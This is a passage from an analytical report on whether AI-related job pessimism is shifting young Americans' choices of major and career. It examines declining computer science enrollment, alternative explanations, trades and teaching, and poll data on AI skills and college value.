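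The latest figures could still change because only 46% of institutions had submitted data, according to Palmer and Knott's *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (2026). The previous year's revisions were small. *Community colleges again lead enrollment increases* (CC Daily, 2025) reported preliminary declines of 7.7% for undergraduates at four-year colleges and 15% for graduate students, and the final figures were 8.1% and 14.0%.

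Some of the missing students moved to neighboring subjects. Data science and data analytics had more than 35,000 students in fall 2025, up from a few hundred in 2020, according to Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering*. That entire increase is still smaller than the 53,000 students that computer science lost. Others study AI alongside a different major, which enrollment counts by major don't show. Fortune (2026) describes professors who are busier than ever teaching AI to students from other fields.

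The number of computer science majors began to fall before Gen Z's pessimism about the job market jumped between April 2025 and March 2026. TechSpot reports that the number at the University of California fell 6% from 2024 and 9% over two years, so it had already fallen about 3% in the first of those years. At Princeton, 150 engineering students in the class of 2026 chose computer science, compared with 117 in the class of 2027 and 74 in the class of 2028, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*.

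High school students also seem to be turning away from programming. The blog techunpacked reports that about 17% fewer students took the Advanced Placement programming exam in 2026 than in 2024, while the numbers taking the biology, chemistry and physics exams each rose by double-digit percentages.

### Whether AI is the cause

Tuition costs are a poor explanation for the decline in computer science enrollment. They would affect other majors at the same colleges too, but health enrollment at four-year colleges rose 6.2% in fall 2026, and engineering enrollment was growing that spring. Computer science enrollment also fell at two-year colleges, which are cheaper.

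Visa policy matters much more for graduate students than for undergraduates. The National Student Clearinghouse found that in fall 2025 the number of international graduate students fell by 5.9%, or about 10,000, while the number of international undergraduates rose by 3.2%. Graduate computer science programs lost about 31,000 students that term. Even if all 10,000 international students would have studied computer science, they would account for only about a third of that loss, unless international enrollment grew in other fields and hid a larger drop in computer science.

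The decline in graduate enrollment is weak evidence about AI, because other sciences shrank too. The 10% drop reported in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) covered science, engineering and health programs together. New caps on graduate loans may have reduced enrollment in fall 2026, but they came too late to affect fall 2025.

Earlier growth explains part of the undergraduate decline. The number of computer science majors quadrupled between 2005 and 2023, and the largest classes are now graduating. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of university computing departments, found a record number of computer science bachelor's degrees, up 12.8% in a year. When a large class graduates and an average one replaces it, total enrollment falls even if no student has turned away from the subject.

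But the number of new bachelor's students in computer science also fell, by 12.9% in the survey. The Computing Research Association found that new bachelor's enrollment across all computing subjects rose by 1.2%, though from a different set of departments. Both results could be right if new students are choosing other computing degrees instead.

Technology layoffs are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Computer science enrollment also dropped in the late 1980s and after the dot-com crash, and recovered both times, according to Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. Students reacted to bad news about technology jobs long before ChatGPT. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that the economist Jacob Light, who found the first drop in computer science course enrollment in about two decades, considers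 it a warning sign but not proof that AI is responsible.

AI is probably still a substantial cause. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, named it as an influence in WBHM's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors*. His view is consistent with the high share of technology students who had thought about leaving because of AI. But layoffs and AI aren't fully separate causes, because some companies have blamed AI for their cuts. Whether or not those companies are right, a student who reads about the cuts has a reason to choose another major.

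### Trades, teaching and other work thought safe from AI

Skilled trades have attracted more students, but the growth began before the sharp rise in pessimism. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the number of registered apprentices aged 24 and under rose 20% from 2022 to 2024. In fall 2025, enrollment at two-year colleges rose 10.4% in mechanics and repair and 8.3% in engineering technician programs, according to The Washington Times (2025).

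YPulse's *Trade school enrollment has surged while graduate school enrollment has stalled* reports a 10.2% rise for trade schools in spring 2026, but that figure covers all undergraduate certificates, which include many subjects besides the trades. Public two-year colleges with a strong vocational focus grew by only 2.8% that spring, after two years of strong growth, while colleges that mainly prepare students to transfer to a four-year degree grew by 5.5%. If fear of AI were moving many students from academic study into the trades, the vocational colleges should have grown faster. Bachelor's programs also gained about as many students as certificate programs, 85,000 and 86,000 respectively, according to The Washington Times (2026).

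Fortune (2026) links the popularity of community colleges and trade schools to rising tuition and a weak entry-level job market. A student can choose an electrician's course because it is cheap, without thinking about AI, so cost is a strong rival explanation for this trend, unlike in computer science.

Enrollment may also understate interest in the trades. In a survey of school students summarized by ACTE, an association for career and technical education, about half were interested in a skilled trades course but three in ten had taken one. A third of those who wanted to take one couldn't, because their school didn't offer one or didn't have enough places.

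Evidence about graduates who change careers is mostly anecdotal. Yoder describes Keon Davis, a marketing student who watched ChatGPT automate parts of his internship and became a third-grade teacher instead. Teachers of Tomorrow, which trains people from other careers to teach, received 30% more applications in 2026 than in 2025, and its chief executive said many applicants feared that AI would eliminate their previous jobs. Programs like this can also grow because other employers are hiring less.

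The number of applications each graduate sends wouldn't show whether young people are changing their studies or careers. The engineer in NPR's example sent about 450, which shows how hard she was looking but not whether she had given up on engineering. AI also makes applications quicker to write, so the number could rise even if the job market stayed the same.

### Learning to use AI

Gen Z workers were less likely than Millennial or Gen X workers to be learning AI skills in April 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people with jobs whether they were learning new skills so that they could use AI to be more productive at work. Among Gen Z workers, 32% said they were, compared with 44% of Millennials, 45% of Gen X, 23% of Baby Boomers and 39% of all workers.

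The gap of about 8 points between Gen Z and older workers may be chance, because its margin of error is about ±12 if the poll reached 120 Gen Z workers. Type of work could also explain most of the gap, since 55% of white-collar workers were learning AI skills but only 22% of blue-collar workers were. If Gen Z had 20 more blue-collar and 20 fewer white-collar workers per hundred than older workers did, that alone would lower its figure by 6 or 7 points. The poll also came before the jump in Gen Z's pessimism, so it can't show whether young workers responded by training more.

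Younger adults are also less convinced that colleges should teach AI. Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026) reports a phone survey of 1,210 adults from April 9 to 13, 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The survey asked everyone how important it was for college students to learn to use AI, and asked the 654 with at least an associate degree whether their degree had been worth the cost. The youngest group, aged 18 to 34, includes some Millennials.

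| Age | Very or somewhat important to teach students to use AI | Own degree was worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 66% | 89% |
| 35–49 | 76% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 83% | 78% |
| 65 and over | 77% | 83% |
| All | 74% | 78% |

A fifth of people aged 18 to 34 thought teaching AI was not important at all, which doesn't fit the idea that job fears make young people eager for AI training. They may worry about AI's effect on learning, since 58% of the age group thought students were more likely to use AI to avoid learning than to help them learn.

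### Whether young people are giving up on college

Young graduates were the most satisfied with their degrees. The 21-point gap between those aged 18 to 34 and those aged 35 to 49 is probably real, since its margin of error would be about ±14 points even if each group had only 100 degree holders. But the question was about degrees people already had, and someone who graduated in 2019 and found a good job can be glad of the degree and still doubt that one started now would pay off. Among people of all ages who said their degree wasn't worth it, 58% gave cost as a major reason and 25% a lack of good job opportunities.

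Opinion about college has changed much more than enrollment. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 31% of Americans called a college education very important in August 2026, down from 70% in 2013. The share of high school graduates who went straight to college fell only from 68% in 2014 to 63% in 2024. The two trends cover different people, since most survey respondents were long past choosing a college.

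Pessimism about jobs may keep some young people in education. Barshay notes that enrollment usually rises when work is scarce, as it did from 2008 to 2011. In the Gallup survey, 12% of students said concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason for enrolling. Students who think about dropping out mostly have other reasons, most often stress and mental health, followed closely by cost, according to Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026).

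### How far behavior has moved

Outside computer science, young people's choices of study and career have changed much less than their opinions. Four-year colleges have about 128,000 fewer computer science undergraduates than two years ago, a drop equal to less than 1% of all US undergraduates. Gen Z's pessimism about the job market rose by 20 points in less than one year.

Young people who expect AI to reduce job opportunities won't necessarily change their studies or careers, though. A nursing student with that expectation has no reason to leave nursing, and a third-year accounting student may decide that switching would cost too much. It is fairer to compare expectations and behavior within the fields that AI affects most. In computer science, the response has been large and is still growing.

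The Clearinghouse already follows individual students to see who returns for a second year. If it also published how many leave each major and where they go, researchers could check the 16% who say they changed because of AI. They could then rank majors by how exposed the related occupations are to AI. If AI is the main cause, subjects such as accounting and marketing should also lose students, while a slump limited to technology companies would mostly affect computing. Gallup could also repeat its question, which it asked five months before Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll.
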